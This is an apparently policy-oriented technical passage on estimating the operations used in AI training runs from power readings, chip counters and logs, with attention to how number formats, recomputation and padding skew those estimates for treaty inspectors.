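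The median error was 10.4%, so half the configurations had larger errors. A longer run wouldn't necessarily reduce the error, because a real training run repeats much the same step and may repeat the same error. When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

An earlier experiment by the same researcher used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with one NVIDIA GPU. Its power sensor measured the combined power of the GPU and the main processor, and all training was in FP32. Of 26 configurations, 21 kept the GPU busy enough to include. The mean error was 4.5%, although 59% of the random splits had at least one configuration with an error above 10%. The V100 result is worse, but that test was more realistic, with two chips that had to exchange data and four times as many configurations.

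Neither experiment is close to a large training run. The V100 models had to fit in 16 GB of memory and were all trained in FP16, and the researcher calibrated the estimator on known workloads from the same script and the same chips. An inspector would have to recalibrate for each type of chip. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a published figure of 0.70 picojoules per FP16 matrix operation for NVIDIA's A100, while *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses 0.52 for the H100. If both figures are right, each operation takes less energy on an H100, so an estimator calibrated on A100s would count only about three quarters of the operations on H100s.

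### Why the number format matters

An estimator that divides energy by a fixed cost per operation is wrong whenever the real cost differs:

estimated operations / true operations = real energy per operation / calibrated energy per operation

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy used per additional operation on an A100. On matrices of zeros, it was 0.77 picojoules in FP16 and 0.53 in INT8. An estimate calibrated on FP16 would therefore be only 69% of the true number of INT8 operations.

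The evidence for FP8 comes from running trained models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that FP8 versions used 0.79 times as much energy as BF16 versions on eight H100s. If the ratio were the same in training, an estimate that inferred operations from energy use and assumed BF16 would undercount them by 21%.

The undercount could be larger on newer chips under heavy load. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joule is FLOP* that large matrix products routinely push a chip to its power limit, about 1,000 watts for NVIDIA's B200. The chip then lowers its clock speed to stay within the limit, so the energy it uses is roughly the limit multiplied by the running time. Measured energy therefore indicates how long the chip ran, but the chip completes more operations in that time when the number format is narrower.

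*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by the NVIDIA engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), reports that a GB200 processed large matrices 1.84 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and 3.43 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16. If the chip draws the same power in all three formats, an FP8 operation uses 1 / 1.84 = 0.54 times as much energy as a BF16 operation, and an NVFP4 operation uses 0.29 times as much.

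| Basis | Format | Energy relative to 16-bit | Estimate for a run of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, additional operations | INT8 | 0.69 | 6.9 × 10^23 |
| H100, running finished models | FP8 | 0.79 | 7.9 × 10^23 |
| GB200, assuming constant power | FP8 | 0.54 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| GB200, assuming constant power | NVFP4 | 0.29 | 2.9 × 10^23 |

The GB200 ratios are close to the weights under bit-weighted counting, which are 0.50 for FP8 and 0.25 for FP4. An estimate from power readings on a fully loaded chip is therefore closer to a bit-weighted total than to an equal count.

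No fixed correction for FP8 would work in every case. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that FP8 could use up to 56% more energy than BF16 when a model handled only 8 to 16 requests at a time, at least partly because such small batches left more of the chip's FP8 capacity idle. An estimator calibrated on BF16 would overcount operations under those conditions.

Even a known format leaves a wide range. Kimpson and colleagues found that the values in the matrices alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.9. Including the chip's idle power, an FP16 operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A reading of 400 megawatt-hours, or 1.44 × 10^12 joules, is therefore consistent with

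1.44 × 10^12 / (2.19 × 10^−12) = 6.6 × 10^23 operations

or, at 1.10 picojoules, with 1.3 × 10^24. The V100 experiment avoided most of this variation because all its configurations trained on the same kind of random data.

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how many undeclared operations a power meter might fail to rule out, assuming the inspector can confirm the format of the declared work. Their upper bound is 1.16 times the number of operations the chip could perform in that format over the whole period. The bound would fall to 0.34 if the inspector repeated the declared work on its own chips and knew the clock speed of the developer's chips, but no method for checking clock speed is ready for use.

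Power readings are more useful for checking a detailed declaration than for estimating operations directly. Karfakis and colleagues predicted the energy of training steps on A100s from the model's dimensions, the number format and the way the chips divide the work, with an average error of 4.4% on one chip and 3.0% on several. A large mismatch between predicted and measured energy would give an inspector a reason to ask questions, but a match would be weaker evidence because different combinations of work can use the same energy.

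A meter also measures the energy used by operations that a nominal count leaves out, such as recomputation and padding. In the figures Karfakis and colleagues use, a multiplication in the padded part of a tile takes 0.37 picojoules, about half the normal amount, because its inputs are zeros. An energy reading therefore includes recomputation in full and padding at about half weight, so an operation count estimated from it matches neither the nominal nor the executed total.

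### Counters on the chip

Chips can also report their activity directly. Pedersen and colleagues use two readings that NVIDIA's data-centre chips already provide, the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are active and the current clock speed:

reading = share of active cycles × clock speed / maximum clock speed

This is much more informative than the "GPU utilisation" in ordinary monitoring software, which counts a GPU as in use whenever any program is running on it. In tests on 500 random matrix products per format and chip, the reading differed from the true utilisation by an average of 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Much of the error on H100s came from padding, which added about 2 to 3% to the operations for large matrices that fit the tiles well and about 5% for other large matrices.

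The counter records the circuits as active whether they multiply 16-bit or 4-bit numbers. To turn the reading into an equal count, an inspector must know how much of the work was in each format. A bit-weighted count doesn't need this information if the chip's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. For DeepSeek-V3, the counter would have shown the matrix circuits active for about 22% of the available cycles, which is also the bit-weighted count's share of the chips' 16-bit capacity. To get the equal count, the inspector would also need to know that 85% of the operations were in FP8.

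Pedersen and colleagues saw the same effect in a real run on 6,144 GB200 chips. When the engineers switched from a mix of BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 to BF16 alone, each chip performed about as many operations per second as before, but the counter reading rose.

The counter also includes recomputation. During the training of a video model, the developers' software reported 26% utilisation, while the counter showed 34%. The software had left out the repeated forward passes, and including them raised its figure to 33%.

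Other disagreements came from wrong formulas. For one mixture-of-experts model, the software reported 54% utilisation and the counter 26%. The software had assumed that the experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model first shortened them to 512. Comparison with the counter revealed the error, and the corrected software figure was 18%, a third of the original and well below the counter's 26%. Across 608 training jobs, the software and counter figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, at a typical utilisation of 25%. That is a relative error of about a quarter, which is larger than the median error in the V100 experiment but includes the jobs with wrong formulas.

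Some counters give partial information about the format. *Penrose* (2025) lists separate A100 counters for the cycles spent on half-precision and on integer matrix products, which would let an inspector separate INT8 work from FP16 work. But according to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), H100s convert FP8 inputs to FP16 under one particular instruction and multiply them in the FP16 circuits. A treaty that weights operations by format would have to specify whether these count as FP8 or FP16.

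Detailed profilers can count the operations executed in each number format, but they slow down the program. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for one set of detailed counters. At that rate, a ten-second training step would take between two and nine minutes. An inspector could still profile a few steps and use the ordinary counters to check that the rest of the run looked similar.

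All of these readings pass through hardware and software that the developer controls. Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and proposes timing and memory tests instead. Those tests indicate whether a chip is in use, which is not enough to count its operations.

### Logs of operations

A log can include the nominal operation count. *CCL-Bench 1.0* takes this count from the logs of Google's TPU chips, where the compiler records the number of model operations in each step. For GPUs, the benchmark has to calculate the count with a formula based on the model's architecture.

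Some proposals would use trusted hardware to count operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure component beside each chip that would keep a running total of the chip's operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes giving each intermediate result a verifiable receipt for the operations that produced it. Adding up the receipts would give the number of executed operations that contributed to a finished model.

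The proposed log stores each chip's total operations as one whole number, which fits easily in 12 bytes. A single total can't be recalculated later under a rule that treats number formats differently. Separate totals for FP32, 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit operations would take only 48 bytes and would work whether or not the rule treats formats differently.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could meter clock cycles or other signs of activity. This might be simpler than counting operations, and would measure how long a chip was busy.

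| Evidence | What it measures | Shows the number format? |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Energy, including recomputation and some padding | No |
| Matrix-circuit counter | Busy time | No |
| Separate half-precision and integer counters | Busy time for each type | Partly |
| Detailed profiler | Executed operations | Yes |
| FlopCounterMode or TPU records | Nominal operations | Only if the log adds it |
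| Proposed trusted log | Executed operations | Only with separate totals |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly says that HFU is easier for an inspector to measure than MFU, which requires the number of tokens.

An inspector can still use a counter to check a nominal log. Dividing the logged operations in each format by the chip's peak throughput for that format gives how long the matrix circuits should have been active. For DeepSeek-V3, this is about 600,000 of the 2.66 million chip-hours. Recomputation and padding would add a few per cent. If the counter showed 900,000 hours, the developer would have to explain the other 300,000.

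### Measurement error and the choice of definition

The next table compares the errors in the V100 experiment with the differences that counting rules create. Each factor is the larger total divided by the smaller one.

| Source of the difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| V100 experiment, median error of the best estimator | about 1.1 |
| V100 experiment, worst under-report | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with or without attention's comparisons | 1.13 |
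| Any run, with or without full recomputation | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3, equal or bit-weighted counting | 1.7 |
| A run wholly in FP4, equal or bit-weighted counting | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all or active parameters | 18 |

Under ordinary conditions, the best V100 estimator was about as accurate as a model count that leaves out attention. The estimator's typical error was much smaller than the difference between counting all operations equally and weighting them by bit width, so a more accurate estimator would do little to settle a dispute over how much an FP8 operation should count.

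The worst under-report matters more for enforcement. With an error of 41%, a run at a cap of 10^24 operations would register as 5.9 × 10^23. An inspector relying on this estimator alone would have to investigate every run with a reading above that level, including many that are well within the cap.
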